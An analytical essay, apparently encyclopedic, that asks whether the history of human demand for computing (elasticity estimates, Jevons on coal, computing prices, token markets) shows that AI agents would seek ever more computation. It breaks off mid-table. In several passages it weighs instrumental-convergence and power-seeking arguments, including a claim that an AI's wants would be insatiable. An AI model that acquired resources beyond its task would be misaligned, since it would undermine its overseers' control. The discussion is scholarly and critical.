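# Human demand for computing as evidence about how much computing machines would want

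## What does it mean for demand for computing to be elastic?

Computing, or computation, is the arithmetic and logical work that machines do, measured in operations or hours of machine time. Its price has fallen enormously since the 1940s, and buyers have kept finding uses for the extra capacity. Some writers on AI hold that a capable agent with almost any goal would also keep finding uses for more computation, and would try to get it. Human buyers seem to offer an early test of this claim, because they have had all sorts of goals and have bought more computing as it became cheaper.

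The claim depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to its final goals. Agents with quite different final goals may still share instrumental ones, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains, since more resources generally help with whatever an agent is after. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this idea is called instrumental convergence, which holds that some means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Computation is an obvious candidate for such a means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it with money and energy among the all-purpose resources, but concedes that supposing such resources help with any end at all requires a good deal of idealization.

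Whether the record of human demand for computing supports any of this depends partly on how much more people buy when the price falls, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand.

### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Written as a positive number, it has the symbol ε. The simplest demand curve keeps ε the same at every price:

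Q = A · p^(−ε)

Here Q is the quantity bought, p is the price, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of buyers, their incomes and the programs they can run. Spending is price times quantity, so it equals A · p^(1−ε). When ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so spending rises as the price falls, and demand is called elastic. When ε is below 1, spending falls with the price, and demand is called inelastic.

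If the price of computing falls by a factor of 100 and A stays constant, the quantity bought rises by a factor of 100^ε and spending changes by a factor of 100^(ε−1).

| ε | Computing bought | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | one tenth as much |
| 1 | 100 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

Buyers in every row compute far more than before. Only those in the bottom row think the cheaper computing worth a bigger budget.

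Treating ε as constant is a simplification. Demand may well be elastic while a falling price keeps making new uses affordable, then become inelastic once the good uses have run out. Estimates for rented computing fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service and one of about 0.5 from a more recent study. Treating A as constant can also mislead. Over several decades populations grow, incomes rise and programmers write new software, so a plot of quantity against price mixes the response to lower prices with growth that would have happened anyway.

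### Jevons on coal

The best-known argument that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it is eighty years older than the electronic computer. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked in *The Coal Question* how long Britain could keep growing at the pace cheap coal had allowed, as its mines got deeper and its coal more expensive. He rejected the common reply that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas".

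Jevons started from the identity that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average consumption of each. If a blast furnace, which smelts iron, needs less coal for the same yield, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig-iron falls, buyers take more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. His favourite example was Scotland, where ironmasters had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet came to burn ten times as much coal in all. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. The steam engine had a similar history. Engineers had made it at least ten times as efficient in under a century, and with each improvement it spread to new work. Thomas Savery's early pumping engine had wasted so much heat that it never came into general use. Jevons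 remarked that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". He also named uses that a slightly cheaper engine would make practical, including the steam plough and pumping town sewage out to farmland.

The Scottish figures are weaker evidence than Jevons suggested. Coal use rose after fuel efficiency improved, but Scotland was industrialising fast anyway, and the figures don't show how much coal use would have risen without the improvement. His claim was also hard to refute, because if total coal use didn't rise within a single trade, he expected that trade's progress to increase activity and coal use in others. He applied what is now called the Jevons paradox only to industry. Households burned about a third of the coal, roughly a ton per person each year, and he accepted that most of what they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

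British coal output did not keep growing. It was about 95 million tons in 1865, by the Mining Record Office figure that Jevons used, and *The death of UK coal in five charts* (Our World in Data, 2019) puts the peak at 292 million tonnes, in 1913. Output stayed fairly high for some decades and then fell steeply from 1960. The UK government's digest of energy statistics, *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), gives 120 thousand tonnes for 2025. Jevons had predicted that the growth must end, but he expected scarcity to end it and scorned people who hoped for a substitute. But natural gas and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power and renewables displaced coal, whose share of British energy fell from more than 95 per cent in 1900 to less than 3 per cent in 2023. In 1936 Keynes called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated", as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports.

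This doesn't refute the point about elasticity, because ε describes how buyers respond to price changes when A is fixed, and the arrival of oil and gas reduced A. But elastic demand in the past guarantees little about future demand, because demand for an input can collapse while people still want the heat and motion it used to provide.

### Why growth in use is not enough

When demand slopes downward, people use more computing at a lower price, whether the elasticity ε is 0.1 or 10. Growth in computing after a fall in price therefore isn't necessarily a Jevons paradox, though writers on AI often call it one. A Jevons paradox requires ε above 1, which means that total spending on computing rises as the price falls.

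Suppose an engine does e units of work per ton of coal, and coal costs c pounds a ton. Ignoring other costs, a unit of work costs c/e pounds. If demand has constant elasticity ε, buyers want A · (c/e)^(−ε) units of work. Dividing by e gives the coal burned, A · c^(−ε) · e^(ε−1) tons. The work done rises with efficiency whenever ε is above 0, but the coal burned rises only when ε is above 1. With ε at 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut coal use to a tenth. If buyers did not respond to the lower cost, it would fall to a hundredth. The extra demand offsets part of the saving, which economists call the rebound effect. Missemer (2012) traces the first outline of the idea to Jevons's book.

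In computing, operations correspond to the work of the engine, and the chips, electricity and money that buyers give up to get them correspond to coal. A chart showing rapid growth in operations is therefore no evidence of a Jevons effect unless we compare it with a chart of the resources used to get them.

The distinction mattered commercially in January 2025, when the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a capable language model that it said it had built cheaply. Investors feared that the industry might need fewer GPUs, the specialised chips on which such models run. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that the "Jevons paradox strikes again" and that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Microsoft had tens of billions of dollars in AI data centres, so he had a financial interest in GPU use rising. *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column in the journal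 IEEE Micro, explains his post by comparing GPUs to coal and runs of an algorithm to turns of a wheel, and concludes that use of the input could plausibly go up or down.

### Derived demand, and what can level off

Almost everyone who buys computing wants it for what it helps produce, such as a weather forecast, a film or a payroll that comes out on time. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that demand for an input comes from demand for its product. Demand for coal to run blast furnaces is another example.

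The derived demand for computing can be much less elastic than demand for the services that use it. For example, a service might cost a dollar to provide, with ten cents spent on computing and ninety on staff and buildings. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the cost of the service falls only to about 90 cents. Even if customers are price-sensitive, with an ε of 1.5, and the provider passes on the whole saving, sales grow by only about 17 per cent. If each sale takes the same amount of computing as before, the use of computing also grows by 17 per cent, and spending on it falls by almost 99 per cent. For use to grow a thousandfold, the provider would have to change how it produces the service, for instance by using machines for work that staff used to do, or somebody would have to invent new services that consist mostly of computing. Long-run growth in computing therefore comes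 largely from new production methods and new products, and an explanation of the growth has to explain those.

The claim that demand for computing has saturated can mean that the number of operations performed has levelled off, or the money spent on them, or the share of income that this money represents. If the price falls a hundredfold and buyers' incomes double, while ε is 1 and A does not change, then operations rise a hundredfold, spending stays the same, and the share of income spent on computing halves. Two people who agree on these facts could still describe the market differently, one as showing a boundless appetite for computing and the other as showing that computing is becoming less important.

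*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites figures according to which the computation done in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6 per cent. Electricity use stayed nearly flat because the machines became more efficient, so it would have been a poor guide to how much computing people wanted.

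In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (signing as John Q, 2005) wrote that computing's share of the economy rises steadily as computing gets cheaper if the elasticity of demand for computation, ε, is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. This assumes that A grows in step with the economy. Only a value very close to 1 would let growth continue at its familiar rate of around 3 per cent a year, which is the knife-edge of the title. He guessed at the time that ε was slightly above 1.

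He also suggested, without working it out, that ε might be close to 1 because perhaps most problems end up like weather forecasting, where steady improvements take exponentially growing amounts of computation. If each doubling of computation is worth the same sum v to the buyer, then Q units are worth v · log₂Q, and one more unit is worth v/(Q ln 2). A sensible buyer stops where that equals the price p. Although this buyer always has a use for more computing, total spending p · Q stays at v/ln 2 whatever the price, so ε is exactly 1.

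### The premises of the comparison

That buyer is a warning about how much the comparison between people and machines can prove. Its argument has these premises:

1. People have used more computing as its price fell.
2. Their use has not saturated.
3. The cause is that computing is useful for almost any goal, and not something peculiar to human buyers.

If the conclusion is only that a machine would accept more computation when it costs next to nothing, it is enough to show that human demand for operations is unsaturated. If the conclusion is that a machine would give up other things to get more computation, or take it from others, the evidence would also have to show that human spending on computing keeps rising. A formal result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Adding free options while keeping the old ones can never lower the best result an agent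 could attain, but it may not raise it, and the guarantee no longer holds once the additional resources have a price. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise distinguishes the modest claim that resources are useful for many goals from the catastrophic version, and argues that the leading arguments do not establish the latter.

The premise about causes is the hardest to check, because a rival explanation fits the same history. Computing sales may have risen because there are many people, they grow richer, and they keep thinking of new things to want. A machine with one unchanging goal might have none of these reasons to want more computing, and then a century of rising sales would be evidence only about people.

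Kurzweil (2007), the inventor and futurist, reports that spending on information technology grew by 18 per cent a year in constant dollars for 45 years, even though a dollar bought twice as much capability each year. He attributes this to new applications that appear once the price is low enough, and points out that nobody was buying iPods for $10,000. If A had stayed constant, these two rates would imply an ε of about 1.24. A surely grew, so this figure is too high by an unknown amount. He was writing about economic growth and considered only human buyers.

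*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) extends the story to AI, calling demand for digital intelligence "un-satiated" and comparing it to demand for coal in the nineteenth century. Its evidence is a simulated market in which the price of tokens, the fragments of text that firms bill for when customers use language models, falls by half. An elasticity above 1 in a simulation reflects the simulation's assumptions rather than observed buying behavior.

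Huston (2025), in *Jevons Paradox and Internet Centrality*, accepts the parallel with coal for the earlier history of computing but doubts that it explains the current construction of AI data centres. He suspects that the dominant firms are building ahead of demand to shut out competitors. If so, some of the recent growth in capacity is weak evidence of how much computing people want.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses human wants to argue about what an AI would want. People want only so much oxygen, but they would take more wealth, or a better world, if it came easily, and one insatiable want among many satiable ones is enough to make the whole set insatiable. Even an AI whose only aim was to paint a particular car red could keep using more resources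 to make sure the car was red. The argument is about the structure of wants and does not draw on the history of computing.

Wiesner and colleagues directly compare past demand for computing with demand from new AI systems, and they find a difference that weakens the analogy between the two. They argue that earlier waves of computing, such as search and video streaming, slowed down as markets matured, and that most workloads eventually reached the limits of the market or of human attention. By contrast, they say that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, have "no natural saturation point" as long as more computing yields better performance. If they are right, the premise that human demand never saturated is false, and the human record understates how much computing machines would use. But their conclusion depends on performance continuing to improve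 with more computing, and it concerns firms that choose to run such models, so it leaves open what a machine itself would want.

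## How far has the price of computing fallen, and what absorbed the extra capacity?

To check whether people used more computing as it got cheaper, we need records of both price and quantity. The price record is long and fairly good, but the quantity record covers only two decades, and almost nobody kept track of what the machines were computing.

### The price of a computation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared clerks, adding machines and computers by their speed on set tasks. He defined one computation per second as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. At that speed, a million computations take 278 hours. In 2006 dollars, they cost about $500 by hand and about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ on a 2006 computer, roughly seven trillion times less. Wages rose over the same period, so the price in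 hours of labour fell 73 trillion-fold.

He found usable prices and speeds for 253 devices. He spread each device's purchase price over its working life, assuming a real interest rate of 10 per cent, depreciation of 10 per cent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. Because the machines changed over time, he measured speed by addition time for the early calculators, by a formula that also counts memory and input for computers up to about 1975, and by benchmark programs after that, then linked the results into one index. Errors can build up in an index linked over such a long period, so he checked it by having a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct count and 410 billion times as fast by the index.

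*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to 2022 by matching the release prices of processors to their scores on SPEC, a standard set of benchmark programs. Both papers give their rates as logarithms, but to different bases. For example, a decline of "19.5 per cent" a year in Coyle and Hampton's table means the price fell by 36 per cent a year. The table below converts all the rates to ordinary yearly falls.

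| Period | Series | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Nordhaus, all devices | under 1% |
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 46% |
| 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 19% |
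| 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 3% |
| 2006–2015 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 28% |
| 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 17% |

The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nearly all of the fall in the price of computing came after 1944.

The later slowdown has a physical cause. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and pack more of them on a chip without the chip drawing more power. After that, heat stopped them from raising the speed of a single processor, so they put several processing cores on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that divides into parts that can run at the same time. On one of Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks, which times a single job in decimal arithmetic, the price of computing rose by about 15 per cent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that buyers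 doing AI work may have helped push it up, along with pandemic shortages. If so, demand affected the price as well as the price affecting demand.

GPUs do divide their work in this way, and their price kept falling faster. But Coyle and Hampton had no figures for how much computing people did on GPUs, so they assumed a share. The combined price fell by about 4 per cent a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5 per cent of the total by the end of the period, and by about 17 per cent a year if they made up half.

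Neither series measures portability, reliability or connection to a network, and Nordhaus excluded the cost of software. His prices are for whole machines, and the processor accounted for only $218 of the price of an $809 Dell in 2005, with disks, ports, assembly and so on making up the rest. He also thought his figures understated the improvement, because a benchmark can include only tasks that the machines of its day can do, and much of what people ran in 2006 was impossible at any price in 1906. Coyle and Hampton's sample consists mostly of powerful servers, so it provides little evidence about phones. Figures copied from Nordhaus's 2001 draft need particular care, because AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that the axis of one chart in that draft seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude.

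### The growth of capacity

Nordhaus estimated the computing power available per hour worked in the United States, counting one person doing arithmetic by hand as one unit. It was about a thousandth of a unit in 1900, one unit by the middle of the century, and a trillion units in 2005.

Hilbert and López (2011) made the best-known estimate of the world's computing capacity in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They multiplied the number of machines of each type by the speed of that type. General-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. This capacity had grown by 58 per cent a year since 1986, nine times as fast as the world economy. In total, it had grown about 15,000-fold over those 21 years.

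General-purpose computers' share of total computing capacity fell from 40 per cent in 1986 to 3 per cent in 2007, while the capacity of chips built for a single job grew by 83 per cent a year. These figures come from Hilbert and López's work, as collected in Naik's (2014) unvetted notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Together they imply that total capacity grew about 200,000-fold.

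These figures measure what the machines could do if they ran at full speed all the time. Naik cites an estimate from the same authors that personal computers used only 6 to 9 per cent of their capacity. Hilbert and López also had data for only four years (1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007), as they explain in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012). They adjusted their storage and communication figures for better compression software but measured computing only by hardware speed, so their figures miss gains from programs that do the same job in fewer steps.

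Nordhaus's price record and Hilbert and López's capacity record can't be reliably combined to estimate spending or the elasticity of demand. Nordhaus's rates imply that the price of computing fell about a millionfold between 1986 and 2007. If general-purpose capacity grew only 15,000-fold, spending must have fallen by almost 99 per cent, or by more than four fifths using the capacity figure that includes single-purpose chips. But people spent far more on computers in 2007 than in 1986. The mismatch probably arises because the two records use different units. Nordhaus scored new machines on whole tasks, while Hilbert and López counted instructions on every machine in service, including old ones. Each record is still useful for showing the direction and rough pace of change.

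### What people used it for

The first big buyers of mechanical arithmetic wanted faster bookkeeping. By Nordhaus's count, American and European firms made about 820 calculating machines in the 1880s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The cost of a computation was falling by only about 1 per cent a year, too slowly to explain a rise of nearly a thousandfold. Offices were growing and had more ledgers to add up, and the new keyboard machines were faster and more accurate than clerks. Burroughs, which made them, claimed in 1909 that a clerk with a machine could do nine minutes of adding in a minute and a half.

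The 1890 United States census required more counting than adding. It used Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which could only count people in set categories from punched cards and couldn't subtract or multiply. In a government test, the tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, far faster than any other method.

The next use was in ballistics, where gunners needed printed tables of where a shell would land, and each table required calculating thousands of trajectories. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate one trajectory, while ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army funded and received in 1946, needed about 30 seconds. Only a government could afford the machine then, and the government was willing to pay almost any price for speed.

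Payroll and banking brought in buyers who did care about the price. J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, was running its payroll on its own computer by 1954, and Bank of America began to process cheques by machine a few years later. The computer had to cost less than the clerks it replaced, and large employers with repetitive paperwork were the first to meet that condition. Banks also needed a way to get cheques into the machine, so they printed account numbers in magnetic ink.

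VisiCalc, a spreadsheet that went on sale for the Apple II in 1979, recalculated a whole table whenever the user changed a figure. The sums were trivial by the standards of the time, but computers had become cheap enough that one manager could buy one and leave it idle between uses. No one would have left a million-dollar mainframe idle like that.

Games needed speed, because a machine has to redraw the picture dozens of times a second for motion to look smooth. Players will happily buy a faster machine when the graphics improve. According to the figures in Naik's notes, game consoles made up a quarter of the world's general-purpose computing capacity by 2007, compared with 3 per cent for servers and mainframes and 0.03 per cent for supercomputers.

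Web search shows the effect of price most clearly. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003), an account of Google's system by three of its engineers, reported that an average query used tens of billions of processor cycles. On a rough conversion to Nordhaus's units, ten billion cycles would have cost around $900 at the typical price of the 1970s and about a fiftieth of a cent in the early 2000s. Advertisers will pay a few cents to appear beside a search result, so a business that would have been impossible at 1970s prices was very profitable by the early 2000s.

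Mobile video depended on using computing to save bandwidth. Raw video is far too large for a phone network, but successive frames are mostly alike, so a program can remove the repetition and the phone can restore it. Hilbert and López estimate that the usual method shrank video about 20-fold in 1993, 27-fold in 2000 and 60-fold in 2007. Better compression generally takes more arithmetic to encode and decode, and a phone has to decode several dozen frames a second on battery power.

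Cloud services lowered the upfront cost of computing by renting out computers by the hour. Amazon opened its service to the public in 2006. Naik recorded that in 2013 one customer searched 205,000 chemical compounds on rented Amazon machines in 18 hours, for $33,000. Few laboratories would have bought a supercomputer for a job that took less than a day.

Machine learning then benefited from hardware that gamers had paid for. GPUs were designed to draw pictures, but training neural networks uses the same sort of parallel arithmetic, and researchers began using them for this in about 2010. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image classifier that made neural networks popular again, in less than a week on two gaming cards.

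Hardly any of these uses followed from cheap arithmetic alone. Search needed the web, and mobile video needed a wireless network. Some uses also made others possible, which nobody planning a census machine could have foreseen. A history that explains each new use only by the falling price of computing leaves out the uses that never caught on and the other inventions that each success required.

### Early guesses about demand

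People who knew early computers well sometimes thought that a handful would be enough. The stories are popular, but the evidence for them varies.

Douglas Hartree was a Cambridge physicist with more experience of calculating machines than almost anyone in Britain. He is supposed to have thought that three computers, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Vivian Bowden, who had tried to sell computers for the firm Ferranti, recalled the conversation in *American Scientist* in 1970, about twenty years later. Bowden was there, so the story is probably true in substance, but the wording is Bowden's.

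Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, reportedly said that there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers. This too rests on the memory of a colleague, Edward Cannon of the US National Bureau of Standards. A remark Aiken published in 1956 is better evidence of his outlook. He wrote that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills, he would regard it as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". He thought scientific and commercial computing were separate fields that needed separate machines, so a forecast based on scientific work alone would naturally be small.

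The best-known line, that there is a world market for maybe five computers, is usually attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, but no one has found a record of him saying it. IBM traces it to a speech his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to shareholders in 1953. He told them that the company had shown its plans for a new computer to some 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. The figure of five was therefore a forecast for one model on one sales trip.

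Hartree and Aiken seem to have counted the problems that people already solved by calculation and estimated how many machines those problems would need. Their estimate was reasonable, but it missed almost everything that computers would do. We should be careful about drawing a rule from this, because people repeat forecasts that turned out to be absurd and forget the cautious ones that came true.

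### Software that gets slower

Some of the extra capacity went into doing the same job less efficiently. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People now call this Wirth's law, though he credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser. Around 1970 an interactive text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory, and by 1995 editors used a hundred times as much. Wirth accepted that some of the growth came from features people wanted, such as windows and icons, but he blamed much of it on vendors who kept adding features few customers needed and on programmers who had no time to tidy their work.

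The law is not literally true, or computers would have become useless. But software can waste an enormous amount of computing capacity. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes a short program in Python, a popular and convenient language, that took about seven hours to multiply two large matrices. After the program was rewritten in a faster language and fitted to the chip, the same machine did the job in under half a second, more than 60,000 times as fast. Matrix multiplication suits modern chips unusually well, so ordinary programs have less to gain.

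Much of this slack is sensible. Programmers' wages have risen while computing has become trillions of times cheaper, so it often makes sense to waste the machine's time to save theirs. In Naik's example, based on the chemical search above, a computer about a thousand times as fast would let the chemists run code a tenth as efficient and still finish in under 15 minutes. They could then try something, look at the answer and try again, instead of spending days planning one careful run. This use of computing to replace human effort depends on skilled programming being scarce. A buyer who could write efficient code for almost nothing would have much less reason for it.

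### Sorting the growth

The extra capacity could have gone to new users, more use by each user, new uses, or waste. Nobody can divide it exactly among these, but we can set some limits. Nordhaus found "virtually no information" on the mix of applications over time, and Coyle and Hampton had no usage data either.

New users can account for only a small part of the extra capacity. If 1% of people, about 50 million, had used a computer in 1986 and everyone alive had used one in 2007 (far from everyone did), the number of users would have grown about 130-fold. General-purpose capacity grew 15,000-fold, so capacity per user would still have risen more than a hundredfold.

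Most computing capacity was idle in 2007, at least on personal computers. If computers were about as idle in 1986, idleness explains none of the growth in capacity. But it does show that people buy computers for their speed at the moments they need it, so capacity overstates how many operations they want. Slow software is harder to account for, because it keeps processors busy and looks like real use in any count of instructions.

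The remaining explanations are more use per person and new uses, which are hard to separate. A payslip needs about as much arithmetic as it did in 1954, so payroll can't have absorbed a hundredfold rise in computing per user. Games and weather forecasts can use more computing every year for nominally the same purpose, by adding detail. Video calls and search are clearly new uses. I guess that new uses and added detail absorbed most of the growth and that slow software took a large but unknown share, but the figures aren't enough to settle it.

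The extra computing was worth less and less per unit. Nordhaus remarked that the decline in the cost of computation was probably matched by a similar decline in its marginal productivity, meaning the output added by one more computation. When the price is a trillionth of what it was, even a very trivial use can be worth paying for.

### Tokens in 2025 and 2026

Language models are the most recent case, with tokens in place of instructions. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while an index of spending on language models from the firm Silicon Data had doubled since late 2025. Consultants at Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens grew by 450 per cent, which implies that spending rose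 to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

The price of a token can fall because a firm cuts the price of a particular model, because a new and cheaper model matches an old one, or because customers move to weaker models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tried to hold capability fixed in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). It found that the token price of matching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50.

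These figures overstate how much cheaper it has become to complete a task, because newer models often use many more tokens on it. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the task takes five times as many tokens, the task costs half as much as before. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared what it cost to run whole benchmarks, and found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about five to ten times a year. That is very fast by the standards of any earlier computing but well below Epoch's median for tokens, though the two studies use different tests, so the gap is only a rough guide. The cost of running the newest models on the same tests went up, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Bain's analysts saw the same thing in companies, which upgraded to better models instead of keeping the savings and then gave those models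 longer jobs.

No one publishes a full count of the tokens that people use. One of the larger samples comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many firms' models. Economists have studied 380 trillion tokens that passed through it between January 2024 and April 2026. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* puts that at around 2 per cent of global use. OpenRouter's customers tend to be heavy users who shop around for low prices, so they don't represent other users well.

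Part of the recent growth was a familiar kind of waste. For some months, technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. Amazon and Meta dropped their internal token-use leaderboards in May.

Since then the evidence on spending has become more mixed. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, partly because sellers cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut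 their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August, to about $7,200 a month. One month's fall among one company's clients is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and OpenAI said its revenue from businesses had grown by 32 per cent between June and July.

Suppliers are spending on the assumption that demand will keep growing. Roytburg puts the investment at roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year, and some data-centre builders borrowed the money before signing any tenants. This is another reason to share Huston's doubts about using new data centres to measure demand. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work.

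## How much of the growth in use is a response to lower prices?

Bain reports that token use rose 5.5-fold while the cost of each token halved. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity ε would be about 2.5. But the models also improved, more firms started using them, and programmers wrote more software that relied on them. Each of these changes would have raised token use even at a constant price.

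### Movements along the curve and shifts of it

A lower price p moves buyers along the demand curve Q = A · p^(−ε), while a rise in A shifts the whole curve. Sales records show only the combined effect.

In Kurzweil's figures, spending rose 18 per cent a year and capability per dollar doubled each year, so the quantity bought grew by 136 per cent a year. If A, the quantity demanded at a fixed price, grew at a yearly rate g, then the price elasticity of demand was ε = ln(2.36/(1+g)) / ln 2.

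| Yearly growth of A | Implied ε |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 1.17 |
| 18% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.86 |

His two growth rates fit every row equally well. Demand was elastic if A grew by 5 per cent a year, but inelastic if A grew by 30 per cent. If demand had shifted only in step with the world economy, A would have grown by 3 or 4 per cent a year. Faster growth would have to come from things like new software and wider familiarity with computers, which are hard to measure.

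Some of those things result from cheap computing. VisiCalc, for example, needed a computer cheap enough to buy for one manager. So the response to a lower price depends on how long buyers and programmers have to adjust. Within a week, a firm can run its existing programs more often or change supplier. Over several years, it can reorganise its work around computing, and other people can write programs that would have been pointless at the old price. Long-run elasticities are therefore usually larger than short-run ones, but much harder to measure because A has more time to change.

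Sellers also don't change prices at random, which makes buyers' response harder to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of its GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 per cent, three weeks after launching it. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI had made the systems that run the model more efficient, but it was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If efficiency was the reason, the cut had nothing to do with buyers, and any extra use afterwards is a fair measure of their response. But if OpenAI cut the price because customers were leaving, demand was already falling, and the remaining customers would look less responsive than they are. Quality causes a similar problem, since good models have both high prices and many users. Economists call this price endogeneity, meaning that the price depends on the same things that move demand.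 Their usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes the price but affects demand in no other way.

An elasticity measured for one seller is usually larger than the elasticity of demand for computing as a whole. A seller that cuts its price can gain customers from its competitors, and those customers add to its own sales but not to the market's total. We need the elasticity for the whole market to know whether people spend more on computing when it gets cheaper.

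### Rented computers

*Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) compared companies' demand for servers they buy, particular machines they rent, and computing they pay for by the hour from a public cloud such as Amazon's. It found demand extremely inelastic for the first two and modestly elastic for the cloud. Its cloud estimate, for Amazon in 2013, is the elasticity of 1.2 that *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites. Amazon's service was then seven years old and still attracting companies that had run their own servers. When such a company moved to the cloud, Amazon's sales rose even if the company did no more computing than before. The elasticity for computing in general could therefore be much lower than 1.2, as the result for server sales also suggests.

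Later studies of the cloud found weaker responses. They examined virtual machines, which are slices of a physical computer that customers rent as if each were a separate machine. *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (Jin, Peng and Wang, 2026) estimated average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of these machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Brand, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) found an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between machines at a standard price and cheaper spare ones that the provider can take back. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* compiles these estimates, with the caveat that they all concern virtual machines, not computing in general.

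The response can be far smaller over very short periods. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, charges users for the computation each transaction needs. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) uses hourly records of some 23,000 accounts, with instruments for the price, and estimates an elasticity of about 0.03 for computation. At that value, halving the price would raise use by about 2 per cent. The estimate covers only accounts that were already using the network, so it leaves out new users whom a lower price would have attracted.

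### Prices for the same language model

The most careful estimate of how token use responds to price comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses records from OpenRouter. Several providers often sell the same open-source model at quite different prices, because anyone with enough GPUs can run it. Private models usually have a single price everywhere. The paper therefore estimates elasticities only for open-source models, and compares providers of the same model to separate price from quality.

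They had 32,539 observations, each giving the tokens that one provider processed for one model on one day. They regressed the logarithm of tokens on the logarithm of price, the provider's speed, its delay before answering and the maximum length of text it accepted. The coefficient on price is minus the elasticity. They ran the regression three times, holding more factors constant each time.

| Held constant | Coefficient on price | Standard error |
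|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 0.09 |
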